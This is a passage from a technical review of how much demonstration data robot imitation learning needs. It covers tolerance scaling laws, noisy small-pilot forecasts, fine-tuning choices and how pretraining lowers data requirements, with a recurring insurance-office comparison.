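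Varying the conditions within one room is a partial remedy. Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, recorded demonstrations that each changed one thing, such as the lighting, the table's texture or the position of the camera. They retrained the model several times, each time leaving out a different number of the demonstrations for one or two of these factors, and fitted a power law to the results. The factor with the steepest curve was the most worth recording next. In simulation, collecting 100 extra demonstrations this way gave an average success rate of 66.9%, compared with 55.4% for an equal split between factors.

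The curves also forecast success rates well on real robots. In a task of putting a mouse in a drawer, a curve fitted to results from 0 to 60 demonstrations with varied texture and lighting closely matched the results at 80 and 160. Some of that agreement must be luck, because each model was tested in only about 15 trials, which gives a standard error of roughly 13 percentage points at a success rate of 60%. Zha and colleagues warn that the forecasts are less precise for large amounts of new data.

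Once a model has seen several rooms, more data from one of them can still help in the others. Fang and colleagues trained a block-sorting model on 25 demonstrations from each of four rooms, then added 48 corrections. When all 48 came from one room, the score in that room rose from 0.52 to 0.86, and the average in the other three rose from 0.66 to 0.87. When each room contributed 12, the score was 0.81 in the first room and averaged 0.93 in the other three.

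A team that wants a robot to work anywhere therefore does better to spread even a small pilot over several rooms and to test in rooms kept entirely out of training. Testing on random recordings held back from every room would only measure performance in familiar places.

The insurance office may have the same problem, with insurers' portals in place of rooms. If all 200 of its recordings come from one portal, its 70% accuracy and any forecast from it apply to that portal. If they cover ten portals, the office can train on nine and test on the tenth, holding out each portal in turn, without recording anything new.

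## Robotic assembly: how tighter tolerances raise the requirement

A factory robot that works at one bench doesn't have to cope with new rooms, but it may have to push a plug into a socket with less than a millimetre to spare, thousands of times a day. How much demonstration data it needs depends heavily on the tolerance, meaning how far off the robot can be and still succeed, and on how many failures the factory will accept.

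Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured both effects with a simulated robot arm. They varied the tolerance of three tasks:

- **Peg insertion:** the clearance between a square peg and its hole, from 10 mm down to 4 mm.
- **Stacking:** half the width of a slender block that the robot has to stand on another, also from 10 mm to 4 mm.
- **Ball rolling:** the radius of a circle that the ball has to pass through, from 200 mm to 35 mm.

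At each tolerance, they trained the same kind of model on datasets of different sizes, with examples ranging from 200 to 2,000 demonstrations. Software produced the demonstrations. Scripts that knew the exact position of every object moved the pegs and blocks, and a controller trained by trial and error rolled the ball. People are less consistent than scripts, so the numbers below may not apply to human demonstrations.

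Each point on the learning curves comes from a single training run, because one run took about 20 hours on a powerful graphics processor. The researchers tested each model repeatedly during training, with 100 attempts per test, and averaged its three best results, which probably makes the success rates a little too high.

### Success rate at a fixed tolerance

For a fixed tolerance, Xu and colleagues fitted

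log(1 − SR) = a·log N + b

where SR is the success rate, N is the number of demonstrations and the logarithms are natural. This "success law" is the power law without an error floor, and the size of a (which is negative) is the exponent.

| Task | Tolerance | Exponent | Increase in data that halves the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | 10 mm | 0.72 | 2.6 times |
| Peg insertion | 7 mm | 0.58 | 3.3 times |
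| Peg insertion | 5 mm | 0.35 | 7 times |
| Peg insertion | 4 mm | 0.19 | 38 times |
| Stacking | 10 mm | 0.26 | 14 times |
| Stacking | 5 mm | 0.11 | about 550 times |
| Stacking | 4 mm | 0.06 | about 100,000 times |
| Ball rolling | 200 mm | 0.50 | 4 times |
| Ball rolling | 35 mm | 0.07 | about 20,000 times |

In all three tasks, the exponent shrank steadily as the tolerance tightened. The largest factors are very rough, because an exponent rounded to 0.06 could be anything from 0.055 to 0.065, which puts the factor anywhere from 43,000 to 300,000.

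Going from 90% to 99% success cuts the failure rate to a tenth. With pegs, the success law implies that this takes 24 times as much data at 10 mm and about 180,000 times as much at 4 mm.

A small pilot would have revealed little about the pegs. At 2,000 demonstrations, the fitted lines give 33% success with a 10 mm clearance and roughly zero with 5, 6 or 7 mm. The higher figure at 4 mm, 9%, is probably an effect of noisy single runs. The peg experiments must therefore have included larger datasets than the examples.

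Model size mattered too. When Xu and colleagues first trained a standard network to roll the ball, its success rate stayed low and hardly changed with more data. A larger network trained on the same task followed the success law almost exactly. A team with only the smaller network could easily have concluded that more demonstrations would not help.

### The finest tolerance a system can reach

The researchers then fixed the success rate and asked how the number of demonstrations depends on the tolerance, P:

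log N = m/(P − c) + n

In this "precision law", m and n are fitted constants and c is the system's precision limit in millimetres. No number of demonstrations is enough for a tolerance of c or tighter. Earlier sections also used c for the error floor, which sets a similar limit but is not a length.

For pegs, c was 2.35 mm. For a 70% success target, the law gives about 1,900 demonstrations multiplied by a factor that depends on the gap between the clearance P and c. The factor is 7 at a clearance of 10 mm and about 8,600 at 4 mm. Halving the gap squares the factor, so the requirement rises more steeply as the clearance approaches 2.35 mm.

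Xu and colleagues found that they could move this limit by changing the system:

| Peg insertion system | Finest clearance, c |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.35 mm |
| Without the wrist camera | 3.85 mm |
| With a more direct demonstrator | 1.27 mm |
| With less variation between attempts | 1.00 mm |

The baseline robot had one fixed camera and one on its wrist, which saw the peg and hole from close up. Removing the wrist camera reduced the margin between a 4 mm clearance and the limit from 1.65 mm to 0.15 mm.

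Surprisingly, the less reliable of two demonstration scripts produced the model that could reach finer clearances. The baseline script made two extra corrections at the mouth of the hole before pushing the peg in, and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. The direct script tried to push the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but the researchers discarded its failures and trained on the rest. They think the baseline script's extra corrections made the task harder for the model to learn, probably because the peg looks much the same before a correction as before the final push. However, each usable recording from the direct script takes about two attempts.

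In the last variant, only the positions of the objects changed between attempts. The baseline also varied the objects' orientations and sizes and the location of the hole, so a factory that holds parts in a fixed position in effect gains precision without collecting more data.

### A close fit without a tested forecast

The precision law fits very well, with an R² (the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for) of about 0.97 or higher for every task and target. But Xu and colleagues fitted it to values of N that they calculated from the success law rather than measured, extrapolating beyond the measured dataset sizes where necessary.

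At 2,000 demonstrations, the success law gives 43% success for 10 mm stacking and 10% for 4 mm stacking. Extending the law to 70% success at 4 mm gives a requirement of about 180 billion demonstrations, which would take 5,700 years at one second each. Allowing for rounding, the requirement is between 20 billion and 2 trillion.

Since the precision law was fitted to values from the success law, the two should give similar answers. They don't, as a calculation from the published constants for a 70% target shows:

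| Task and tolerance | Demonstrations, success law | Demonstrations, precision law |
|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion, 10 mm | 6,200 | 13,400 |
| Peg insertion, 5 mm | 101,000 | 536,000 |
| Peg insertion, 4 mm | 690,000 | 16 million |
| Stacking, 10 mm | 23,000 | 203,000 |
| Stacking, 5 mm | 33 million | 10 billion |
| Stacking, 4 mm | 180 billion | 2,900 trillion |

The estimates for 4 mm stacking differ by a factor of about 16,000, and by more than 1,000 even after allowing for the largest possible rounding error. The fits are too close for scatter to explain this gap, so at least one set of constants probably contains a mistake.

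The high R² values are also weaker evidence for the law than they look. The requirements for the three target success rates come from the same fitted line at each tolerance, so they are not three separate tests. The researchers also chose c to make R² as high as possible. If the fit without the wrist camera used the same five clearances, 1/(P − c) is 6.7 at 4 mm and below 0.9 at the other four. A straight line through a cluster and one distant point will nearly always have a high R².

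The experiments support the broad finding that tighter tolerances make each improvement require more data, since the exponents fall in all three tasks. They don't show that the precision law can forecast a requirement. To test that, researchers would need to fit the law to the looser tolerances, collect the number of demonstrations it predicts for a tighter one, and check the success rate. Xu and colleagues suggest that engineers could use the law this way with relatively few training runs, but they did not test this.

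### Tight clearances on real robots

Real robots that learn only by imitation also fail abruptly as clearances tighten, though at much finer clearances than the simulated one. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reach to Insert*, had a robot pick up metal pegs of five shapes and insert them into matching holes. They used 100 human demonstrations per shape to train the robot to bring the peg to the hole.

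| Training method | 1.5 mm clearance | 0.25 mm | 0.05 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Imitation, then trial and error for the insertion | 97% | 79% | 52% |
| The same, with touch sensing during training | 97% | 95% | 67% |

Each figure comes from 75 attempts. When a peg jammed, the force shifted it in the gripper, and the robot trained only by imitation had not learned to recover. The trial-and-error stage usually took about 30 minutes, and a person stepped in when necessary. Meng and colleagues did not vary the number of demonstrations, so their results can't show whether the requirement follows the precision law.

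Robots can insert parts with much smaller clearances when they use other sensors or training methods. In *PACE* (2026), a widely used camera-based imitation model succeeded in 30% of insertions at 3 mm clearance and none at 0.1 mm, while a model with touch sensing succeeded in 80% at 0.1 mm. *InsertAnything* (2026) trained models entirely in simulation, with force feedback, and the models inserted real parts at 0.02 mm clearance without any real-world demonstrations. The 2.35 mm limit in the simulation study is therefore due to that robot, its cameras and its training data, not to the task of inserting pegs.

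Precise tasks can also be much harder than others for the same robot and recipe. In *mimic-one*, Nava, Montesinos and colleagues (2025) trained a robot hand to insert a battery, using the 528 recordings left after filtering out the poorer ones. It succeeded in 37.5% of attempts, up from 12.5% with half the data. The same recipe succeeded in 93.3% of attempts at picking up loaves of bread.

### From 90% to 99% success

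Few real-robot experiments measure how much data it takes to remove the last failures. One of the more useful is *Scaling Helix*, by the humanoid robot company Figure, which trained the same model on between 10 and 60 hours of human demonstrations. The robot had to turn packages so that a scanner could read their barcodes. Its success rate rose from 88.2% to 94.4%, so six times the data cut the failure rate by slightly more than half.

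Fitting a power law with no floor to those two results gives an exponent of about 0.42. The fit predicts 90% at about 15 hours and 99% at about 3,800 hours, roughly 250 times as much data. This is a guess from two measurements, and any floor above 1% would make 99% unattainable. The task doesn't involve tight clearances, so inserting parts could require even more data.

*Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (Kernbach, Bargmann and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a forecast of how much data is needed. The researchers trained a real robot to plug in a car-door connector using between 10 and 300 human demonstrations. With 300, which took 68 minutes to record, it succeeded in all 90 test attempts. They assumed 300 would also be enough for several other connectors and recorded that many for each. The average success rate across connectors was 92.8%, which they consider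 too low for industrial use.

Even the perfect score left considerable uncertainty, because a robot with a true success rate of 97% has about a 6% chance of succeeding 90 times in a row. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds more than 99% of the time, a team needs about 300 attempts without a failure, or about 3,000 for 99.9%. A team that tests each model 25 or 30 times can't reliably tell whether more data has raised the success rate from 95% to 99%.

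Recording the right moments can take much less effort than recording more complete demonstrations. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) started with models that succeeded in 4% to 53% of attempts on eight tasks, two of them in simulation. They compared two ways of adding 100 recordings to each model's data. One was to record 100 more complete demonstrations. The other was to run the robot for four rounds of 25 attempts, have a person take over when it was about to fail, and retrain on the corrections after each round.

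On a real peg-insertion task, the extra demonstrations raised success from 28% to 48%, and the corrections raised it to 92%. Across all eight tasks, demonstrations raised success by an average of 33 points and corrections by 68. On one simulated task, the extra demonstrations lowered success from 40% to 30%.

A learning curve fitted to complete demonstrations would have overestimated how much recording these tasks needed. The corrections also take human time, because somebody has to watch the robot throughout, and Ai and colleagues did not count those hours. Most of the final success rates were between 90% and 96%. With 25 attempts per real task, 23 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 75% to 98%.

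The clearest real-world example of 99% success with tight clearances used very little data. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a robot inserted power cables with 0.3 to 0.6 mm of clearance and soldered them on an electric-motor production line. It completed 322 of 324 operations (99.4%). The insertion model learned from 185 recordings totaling less than 20 minutes.

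Kim and colleagues achieved this by giving the model less to learn. Programmed movements handled the predictable parts of the job, and a small separate model located the holes so that the insertion model could work from images cropped around them. When a sensor under the motor detected a stuck cable, the robot pulled back a few millimetres and tried again.

Retrying can replace a lot of demonstration data. If a robot succeeds in 90% of attempts, notices every failure and gets an independent second chance, it will succeed 99% of the time. Under the success law, the same gain took 24 times as much data even with the loosest pegs. In practice, the second attempt is rarely independent, because whatever caused the first failure may still be there. The robot may also fail to notice that it needs to retry. Both failures on the production line happened because the software registered a cable as fully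 inserted too early. Large-scale pretraining is another way to reach 99%, described in the section on robot models pretrained on human activity.

The insurance office has a similar choice. On its zero-floor curve, going from 95% to 99% accuracy would raise the requirement from 15,000 recordings to about 720,000. If automatic checks, such as whether the amounts on a claim add up, caught four out of five wrong entries and passed them to a clerk to correct, a model with 95% accuracy would leave 1% of claims wrong. The office can estimate how many errors the checks would catch by running them on its pilot model's mistakes.

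## One robot task with 12 to 200 demonstrations: why early results misled

Most of the robot experiments so far trained one model per dataset size and tested it only a few dozen times, so a bend in the learning curve could come from the data or from luck. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) repeated the training and testing on one task with a low-cost robot arm.

The arm had to pick up a green ball lying among red ones and drop it in a basket within 30 seconds. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations. Cowling set 25 aside and arranged the rest into nested sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200, then trained four widely used models on each set. ACT, which plans about three seconds of movement at a time, and Diffusion Policy, which turns random noise into a sequence of movements, learned the task from scratch. Cowling fine-tuned the other two, SmolVLA and π0.5, which were already pretrained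 on recordings of other robots.

Each test consisted of ten attempts, with the balls in ten fixed layouts. For most dataset sizes, Cowling tested several models that differed only in their random seed, which controls the randomness in training. Testing took 17 days and included 1,340 scored attempts.

| Model | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
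| π0.5 | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| SmolVLA | 2 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 25 of 50 | 6 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

### Forecasting from two early points

Suppose a team had stopped after two dataset sizes and extended the trend. A straight line through the success rates would soon pass 100%, so it is better to use the odds of success, which are the successes divided by the failures:

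log(odds) = α + β·log(n)

With 12 demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded 16 times and failed 24 times, so its odds of success were 0.67. With 25, they were 28/12, or 2.33. If the odds had kept growing as the same power of the number of demonstrations, they would have risen by another factor of 10.7 between 25 and 100 demonstrations, to about 25, which is a success rate of 96%. The measured rate was 75%.

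The table repeats this forecast for every model, once using the first two dataset sizes and once using the second and third. Diffusion Policy had no successes with 12 demonstrations, so its first forecast is undefined.

| Model | Forecast for 100 from 12 and 25 | Forecast for 100 from 25 and 50 | Measured at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 98% | 64% | 93% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 65% | 75% |
| SmolVLA | 31% | 92% | 35% |
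| Diffusion Policy | – | 70% | 20% |

The larger pilot improved the forecast for π0.5 but made the forecasts for ACT and SmolVLA much worse. SmolVLA's good forecast from 12 and 25 demonstrations was partly luck, since the same line gives 18% at 50 demonstrations, where the measured rate was 53%.

The pilot would also have misled a team choosing between models. Extending the lines through the results at 25 and 50 demonstrations to a 90% success rate gives about 94 demonstrations for SmolVLA and about 430 for ACT, so the team would probably have chosen SmolVLA. But ACT passed 90% with 100 demonstrations, and SmolVLA never got above 53%.

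The power law without a floor does somewhat better but still fails. It forecasts 92% for π0.5 from the first two sizes and 75% for SmolVLA from the second and third.

Lines like these sometimes predict well. *FOMI* is a handheld device for recording demonstrations without a robot, and *FOMI* (2026) reports average success rates for π0.5 of 42.0%, 59.1% and 78.4% after fine-tuning on 25, 50 and 100 recordings per task. The line through the first two results predicts 74% at 100 recordings, close to the reported 78.4%. Averaging over several tasks probably helped by reducing the effect of any one task's quirks.

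### Curves that cross

π0.5 led ACT by 43 percentage points with 25 demonstrations, but ACT led by 18 points with 100. A team that chose π0.5 from the early results and then collected 200 demonstrations would have gained nothing from pretraining, at least with these training recipes.

π0.5's early lead is far too large to be chance, but the evidence that ACT later overtook it is weaker. The gap at 100 demonstrations is borderline, and the gap at 200 could easily be noise. Cowling also tested the two models on different days, and the room was darker for π0.5, so it is safer to conclude only that ACT caught up.

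ACT did not catch up in a similar study with the same type of arm. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, taught a robot to grasp the loose end of a surgeon's thread. π0, an earlier model in the π0.5 family, succeeded in 65% of attempts with 64 demonstrations and 75% with 160, while ACT was still at 50% with 160. Grasping a thin thread needs good depth perception, and most failures came from reaching too far or not far enough. It is unclear whether ACT would overtake π0 with more demonstrations.

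### Arms that never moved

In 282 of the 1,340 attempts, the arm did not move for the full 30 seconds. Cowling traced much of this to the recordings. The operator usually waited before moving, for a median of 2.8 seconds, and these pauses made up 17% of all recorded frames. A model that copies them accurately learns to stay still in the starting position.

When Cowling trained Diffusion Policy on the original recordings, the arm failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts and succeeded in three. After Cowling cut the idle period from the start of each recording, the arm failed to start in 15 of 150 attempts and succeeded in 49. The tables above show Diffusion Policy's results with the trimmed recordings. With the original recordings, the learning curve was nearly flat from 12 to 200 demonstrations. More recordings with the same pause would not have helped, but extrapolating the curve would have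 wrongly suggested that Diffusion Policy could not learn the task.

SmolVLA was trained on the untrimmed recordings, and the arm failed to start moving in 94 of 200 attempts. It started most often with 50 demonstrations, which explains most of the peak in success rate there. Among attempts in which the arm moved, the success rate was 11%, 33%, 66%, 61% and 71% across the five dataset sizes, so the drop after 50 almost disappears. A forecast based only on those attempts would still have been too high, at 88% for 100 demonstrations.

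Nobody has fully explained why some models copy the pause and others don't. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA plan about 1.6 seconds ahead, less than the typical pause, so at the start of a recording the correct plan is often to do nothing. ACT plans 3.3 seconds ahead, and most of its plans from the starting position include some movement. But π0.5 plans no further ahead than SmolVLA, and its arm always moved. Two Diffusion Policy models that Cowling retrained on the untrimmed recordings also started in 12 of 20 attempts.

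### Which weights to fine-tune

Cowling first fine-tuned π0.5 with low-rank adaptation, which is popular because it needs less memory. The method keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, in this case 0.07% of the model. The robot succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts and did not improve with more data.

Cowling then trained the entire part of the model that produces movements, about 17% of its weights, on the same recordings for the same number of updates. The robot succeeded in 130 of 200 attempts. Changing which weights were trained raised the success rate by 61 percentage points, a larger difference than between 12 and 200 demonstrations for any model except ACT. As with machine translation, the data requirement depended heavily on how the model was trained.

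The first method may not be inherently worse. In one small test with 100 demonstrations, raising its learning rate tenfold increased the score from 0 to 5 out of 10. But a team that tried only the standard settings would have seen a flat learning curve and might reasonably have given up on π0.5.

### A fixed training length

Cowling trained each model for the same number of updates at every dataset size, so a model with more demonstrations trained on each one fewer times. ACT went through the 12-demonstration set about 130 times and the 200-demonstration set about 8 times. For π0.5, the figures were 31 and 2.

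The plateau for π0.5 could therefore be a real ceiling or a result of too little training. Cowling considers π0.5 the model most likely to be undertrained, since published recipes train it for at least three times as long. With 25 or more demonstrations, π0.5 got the gripper to the ball in 37 or 38 of every 40 attempts but kept hold of it in only 28 to 31, which either explanation could account for. The gripper itself probably isn't the limit, because ACT reached about 90% with the same one.

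Choosing the training length is a common problem in pilots that compare dataset sizes. If the number of updates is fixed, the model learns each example less thoroughly as the dataset grows, while fixing the number of passes gives small datasets very few updates. The team therefore has to choose the training length afresh at each dataset size, as with other settings, although this multiplies the number of robot tests.

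### How noisy ten attempts are

In 12 cases, Cowling tested the same model twice on the same ten layouts. The two scores differed by two successes on average, and a third of the layouts switched between success and failure, about as many as chance alone would produce.

A table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 69% for a result of 4 out of 10. Cowling estimates that two blocks of ten must differ by about six successes before the gap is clearly more than chance.

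Differences between training seeds add more noise. The four SmolVLA models trained on 50 demonstrations scored 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of 10. If a team had trained one model at each size, its forecast for 100 demonstrations would have been 42%, 62% or over 99%, depending on the seed. With the fourth seed, it could not have made a forecast, because the model trained on 25 demonstrations scored zero. The actual scores with 100 demonstrations were between 2 and 5 out of 10.

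The number of attempts a pilot needs depends on what the team wants to do with the result. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within ten points takes about

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96 attempts

and *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated set of robot tests, recommends at least 100 per task for this reason. Telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 attempts per model, according to *Physical AI*.

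A forecast needs more precision than a single measurement because extending the line magnifies errors in both points. The table shows this effect for the π0.5 forecast from 12 and 25 demonstrations, assuming that the line is correct and that the measured rates stay at 40% and 70% as the number of attempts grows.

| Attempts at each pilot size | 95% interval for a measured 40% | 95% interval for the forecast at 100 demonstrations |
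|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% to 69% | 20% to nearly 100% |
| 40 | 26% to 55% | 72% to nearly 100% |
| 100 | 31% to 50% | 85% to 99% |
| 200 | 33% to 47% | 90% to 99% |

A usable pilot point therefore takes roughly 100 to 200 attempts, and the team should divide them among models trained with different seeds. Testing one model 200 times measures that model accurately but doesn't show how much the results would vary with the seed.

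With 40 attempts per point, as in Cowling's study, the π0.5 forecast was so uncertain that its range includes the measured 75%. The SmolVLA forecast ranged from 69% to 98%, but the measured rate was 35%, a gap that noise can't explain. With 200 attempts per point, a team would have been confident that π0.5 would reach at least 90%, but it did not reach that rate even with 200 demonstrations. More attempts per point narrow the range around the line, but they can't show that the true curve is about to bend.

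Testing can also take longer than collecting the data. An attempt takes up to 30 seconds, plus 20 to reset the balls, so two pilot points with 200 attempts each take up to five and a half hours. A demonstration takes 17 seconds on average, so even with a similar reset, the operator could record all 200 in about two hours. For a task this short, it makes more sense to record all 200 demonstrations and test the result. The insurance office can test faster because software can compare a model's entries with hundreds of past claims in minutes.

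Readers often can't judge how noisy published robot results are. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reviewed 113 papers on robot hands, and only 70 of them gave the number of real-world attempts behind their main result.

### Could a cheaper measurement replace the robot?

A team could avoid most of this testing if open-loop scores predicted success. Cowling (2026) checked this in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* by measuring each model's open-loop error on the 25 demonstrations held back from training.

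For each type of model, the error fell as success rose, but it predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. Among models trained on the same recordings, it didn't usefully indicate which would do best. Across types of model, it was misleading. Diffusion Policy trained on untrimmed recordings had the lowest error but succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. The comparison between types isn't entirely fair, because the error covers a different length of movement for each.

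Much of the mismatch between error on held-out data and success on the robot came from attempts in which the arm never moved. In the recordings, the operator always starts moving eventually, so the held-out data contains no example of a stuck arm. When Cowling counted only attempts in which SmolVLA's arm moved, the error predicted success well, with a rank correlation of −0.81. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and π0.5 had almost the same error. SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of the attempts it started but only 38% of all attempts, while π0.5's success rate was 73% on both measures.

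A more useful measurement was how far each attempt got. ACT's results over its full set of 60 attempts per dataset size show steadier progress when split into stages:

| ACT, out of 60 attempts | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper reached the ball | 6 | 36 | 47 | 59 | 60 |
| Ball reached the basket | 2 | 18 | 26 | 51 | 53 |

With 50 demonstrations, ACT succeeded in only 43% of attempts, but it reached the ball in 78%, and 21 of its 34 failures came after the gripper had reached it. That would have given a team some reason to keep recording demonstrations. Measuring how often the gripper reaches the ball takes no extra robot time, because the cameras are already running.

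### Sudden jumps

Success on a complete task can stay low while the model gradually learns the task's parts, then rise quickly once most of them work. Wang trained a simulated two-armed robot to pick up a cube with one arm and pass it to the other. With 15 or fewer human demonstrations, it succeeded in at most 30% of attempts. The rate jumped between 15 and 20 demonstrations and reached 81.8% with 40, with no clear difference at 50. Each success rate was an average over three training seeds, each tested on 400 starting positions, so test noise is unlikely to explain the jump.

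A team could easily have overestimated its data requirement from results with 15 demonstrations, and would have underestimated it by measuring the curve only between 15 and 20. The choice of demonstrations also mattered near the jump. With 20 demonstrations, choosing widely spread cube positions gave a success rate 16 points higher than choosing at random. With only five, the same strategy did worse than random because it picked the most extreme positions first.

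The jump can come much later. *DynamicManip* (2026), a paper on teaching robots to deal with moving objects, reports results for five simulated tasks with 100 attempts per setting. On a tapping task, the 95% intervals for the success rate were 19–36% with one demonstration, 9–23% with 10, 13–28% with 50 and 45–64% with 200. The results from one to 50 demonstrations showed no sign of the improvement at 200.

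In simulated tests reported in *RoboManipBaselines*, Murooka, Motoda and colleagues (2025) found that success often didn't rise steadily with the number of demonstrations and sometimes fell, even when averaged over five seeds. They suggest that larger datasets contain more varied movements, which don't necessarily help the model. Wang and colleagues attribute the dips in their surgical results to having only 20 attempts per model. Both explanations are plausible, and a team that sees a single dip in its pilot usually can't tell which applies.

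### A robot that has to work faster

A forecast can also fail because the robot's working conditions differ from those of the pilot. In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to pick up a parcel, turn it and slide it into an open-fronted box. A program produced the demonstrations at speeds from half to twice normal. The table gives ACT's success rates over 100 attempts.

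| Demonstrations | Normal speed | 1.5 times normal | Twice normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27% | 23% | 46% |
| 100 | 44% | 65% | 44% |
| 297 | 100% | 91% | 53% |

At normal speed, a team would have seen strong returns from more data, but at double speed, nearly six times as many demonstrations made no clear difference. The training data went up to double speed, so that speed was not new to the robot. The program itself succeeded in only 84% of attempts at double speed, and most of the robot's failures happened because the parcel ended up misaligned in the box.

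A factory that planned its data collection around tests at normal speed and then sped up the line would have seen much worse performance than it expected. It could have found this out earlier by running some of the pilot tests at the faster speed, where performance was already flat between 50 and 100 demonstrations.

The perfect score at normal speed was also partly luck. Enwerem and colleagues trained two more models on all 297 demonstrations with different random starting weights. These models succeeded in 70% and 62% of attempts at normal speed, and 36% and 14% at double speed. The team tested the smaller datasets only with the starting weights that had given the best result, so the curves for the other two sets of weights could look quite different.

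## Robot models pretrained on human activity: how pretraining lowers the requirement

People handle objects all day, and a camera on the head or a sensor on the wrist can record them without a robot. Several companies now pretrain robot models on thousands of hours of such recordings and fine-tune them on a few robot demonstrations of the target task. Generalist, a robotics start-up, has released three models of this kind since November 2025. Its GEN-1 model succeeded in 99% of attempts at several tasks after about an hour of robot data per task, and GEN-1.5 can try some new tasks after a single demonstration.

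A team that starts from a robot model pretrained on human activity needs fewer demonstrations, but it also has to extrapolate a different learning curve. Researchers first measured pretraining's effect on the curve in language models.

### Measuring pretraining in units of data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on ordinary text. When a pretrained model reached a certain loss after fine-tuning on a little Python, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to get there from scratch. They called this extra amount the *effective data transferred*, D_T, and fitted a formula to it:

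D_T = k·D_F^α·N^β

Here D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of weights in the model. For models pretrained on text, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million weights, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters. D_F^α is about 9.7 and N^β is about 770, so

D_T = 19,000 × 9.7 × 770 ≈ 140 million characters

By this formula, a model without pretraining would therefore have needed about 470 times as much Python to perform as well. Hernandez and colleagues read a multiplier of about 1,000 off the measured curves, so the formula's estimate is too low by about a factor of two on their own example.

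The multiplier falls as the team adds data. Ten times as much Python raises D_T only 1.5 times, which cuts the multiplier from about 470 to about 72. A pretrained model's learning curve therefore starts much lower than the from-scratch curve but is flatter. Suppose the from-scratch curve has an exponent of 0.3, so that halving the error above the floor takes ten times as much data. For the same improvement, the pretrained model needs ten times as much total effective data (D_F + D_T), which by the formula takes about 2,800 times as much Python. This figure is rough because the formula fits well only for small datasets. A flatter curve may partly explain why the pretrained π0.5 lost its lead over ACT by 100 demonstrations, although too little training would also explain it.

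The content of the pretraining data also matters. When half of it was code in other programming languages, the fitted constants give a multiplier of about 1,800 in the same example.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest a test that takes little compute for a team deciding whether to buy more data. The team starts by fine-tuning on 1% and 10% of the data it already has. The test suits large datasets better than small ones, since 1% of the insurance office's data would be only two claims.

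### Trading pretraining data for fine-tuning data

Effective data is a comparison with a model trained from scratch, which few teams would now bother to train. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) instead modelled the test loss directly, as a function of pretraining steps and fine-tuning examples. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, did something similar on a larger scale at Google. They fine-tuned language models with 1 to 16 billion weights on translation and summarization, and found that the loss followed a joint law:

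loss = A·X^(−α)·D^(−β) + E

D is the number of fine-tuning examples and E is the floor. X is either the amount of pretraining data or the model size, and each has its own A and α.

At a fixed loss, the law implies that the required amount of fine-tuning data, D, is proportional to X^(−α/β), where X is the amount of pretraining data. The table uses the published exponents to show how many times less fine-tuning data a team needs after doubling X. It covers full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, and low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added weights.

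| Task and method | Twice the pretraining data | Twice the model size |
|---|---|---|
| English–German translation, full | 2.6 times less | 11 times less |
| English–Chinese translation, full | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Summarization, full | 2.4 | 6.8 |
| English–German translation, low-rank | 4.7 | 22 |
| English–Chinese translation, low-rank | about 150 | about 5,000 |
| Summarization, low-rank | 5.4 | 13 |

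The numbers for English–Chinese are huge because β is only 0.025. Extra fine-tuning examples barely helped, so it would take an enormous number of them to match an improvement from any other source. Even with full fine-tuning of the English–German model, where β is 0.15, halving the loss above the floor through fine-tuning data alone would take about 100 times as many examples.

Zhang and colleagues held back some of the settings in each experiment to test the law, and most of the predictions were close. Predictions for the 16-billion-weight model were poor on English–Chinese, particularly with low-rank adaptation. They attribute this to having only four smaller sizes to fit and to an unstable pretraining run for the largest model. Both explanations are plausible, but a team planning a larger model would need this kind of prediction.

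The fitted floor also does not depend on X. If that is right, more pretraining reduces the data needed to reach a given target but does not make a target reachable if the floor rules it out.

### Two controlled studies with robots

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at Toyota Research Institute directly measured how much pretraining reduces the data requirement. They pretrained models on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations (not human activity), fine-tuned them on single tasks, and compared them with models trained from scratch on the same tasks. They ran 1,800 real-world trials, in which the scorer did not know which model was in control, and more than 47,000 simulated trials.

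The pretrained models matched the models trained from scratch with a fifth to a third of the task data. On a long real-world task, setting a breakfast table, a pretrained model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations got further than a from-scratch model trained on all of them. The from-scratch model never finished the task in 50 attempts.

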